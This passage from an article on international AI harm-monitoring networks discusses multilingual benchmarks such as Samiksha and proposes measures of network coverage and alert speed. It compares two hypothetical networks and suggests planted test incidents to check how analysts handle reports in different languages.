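The second pledge could expose failures before users encounter them. Bhatia and colleagues call it a large step forward but worry that it will become a box-checking exercise. They cite a Microsoft Research finding that some languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. A translated test can also leave out topics that matter locally. Tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in most Western countries, so an American set of health questions translated into Hindi may barely mention it. For a test suite called Samiksha, Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project instead worked with India's community health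 workers, who could explain which words people use and how long they want answers to be.

This kind of work takes time and has to start again for each place and subject. Companies also choose what to test and which results to release. Bhatia and colleagues want independent evaluators, regular publication of detailed results, and reports to the communities that helped. They also want legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith.

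More than nine months after the summit, no one seems to have published a tally of what each signatory has delivered under either pledge. Some may well have published usage data or test results, but without a common format it is hard to tell new work from work they would have done anyway. Singh hoped that the Global South network would help with compliance. The network could start by publishing a table of the countries and languages for which each signatory has released data.

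### How to measure success

Counting member countries is the easiest way to measure a network's diversity, but a bad one, because the count rises even if a new member government attends two meetings a year and contributes nothing. Four other measures are harder to satisfy with token members.

- *Coverage* should count only active sources, meaning those that have recently sent a report or a nil return that somebody has read.
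- *Time to alert* runs from the event to the first warning that reaches someone able to act.
- *New sources' share* is the proportion of confirmed signals that newer participants reported first. A signal is confirmed when a second team has checked it.
- *Warnings returned* is the share of relevant warnings that reach the newer participants quickly and in a form they can use.

A network can overstate its coverage if it counts languages and sectors separately. If it has a Luo-speaking journalist who follows scams and an English-speaking hospital that reports medical errors, it can claim to cover both Luo and health, even though nobody is watching for bad medical advice in Luo. Counting pairs of languages and sectors avoids this. With 20 languages and 10 sectors, there are 200 pairs.

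Suppose there are two hypothetical networks, P and Q. Each has ten member governments, including four newer members from the Global South, and spends $3 million a year. P pays for its newer members to attend meetings. Q moves $800,000 from its older members' testing teams to local observers, reviewers and a small alert desk.

| Measure | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| Member countries | 10 | 10 |
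| Members from the Global South | 4 | 4 |
| Users with an active source for their country and language | 45% | 70% |
| Language–sector pairs covered | 12 of 200 (6%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Median time to alert, older members | 20 days | 25 days |
| Median time to alert, newer members | 150 days | 45 days |
| Confirmed signals in a year | 40 | 36 |
| Signals that newer members reported first | 2 (5%) | 12 (33%) |
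| Relevant warnings that reached newer members within a week | 6 of 30 (20%) | 21 of 28 (75%) |

Counting flags does not distinguish networks P and Q. Q is far ahead on most of the other measures, but its alerts take five days longer in the older member countries, and those members found 24 signals where P's found 38. Q's newer members made up for only 10 of the missing 14. If one of those 14 was the theft of a frontier model, P may have been the better network that year, so signals need to be rated for severity as well as counted.

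Time to alert can also mislead, because it covers only the events that a network eventually finds. If Q's observers found a loan-scoring fault that had gone unnoticed for two years and P's observers missed it, Q's median time to alert could rise, making P look faster even though Q's detection had improved.

Planted cases would solve part of this problem. Companies send fake phishing emails to their own staff to find out who clicks, and a network could similarly test its analysts with harmless, made-up incidents. Suppose partner clinics submit 20 such reports in English and 20 in Swahili, without warning the analysts. If 16 of the English cases lead to an internal alert within a month but only four of the Swahili ones do, the network knows to look for a fault in how it handles Swahili reports. The organisers would have to label the cases afterwards and keep them out of the public record. The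 test also can't show how many real patients never realised that a chatbot had harmed them, because it starts with a clinic that already knows something is wrong.
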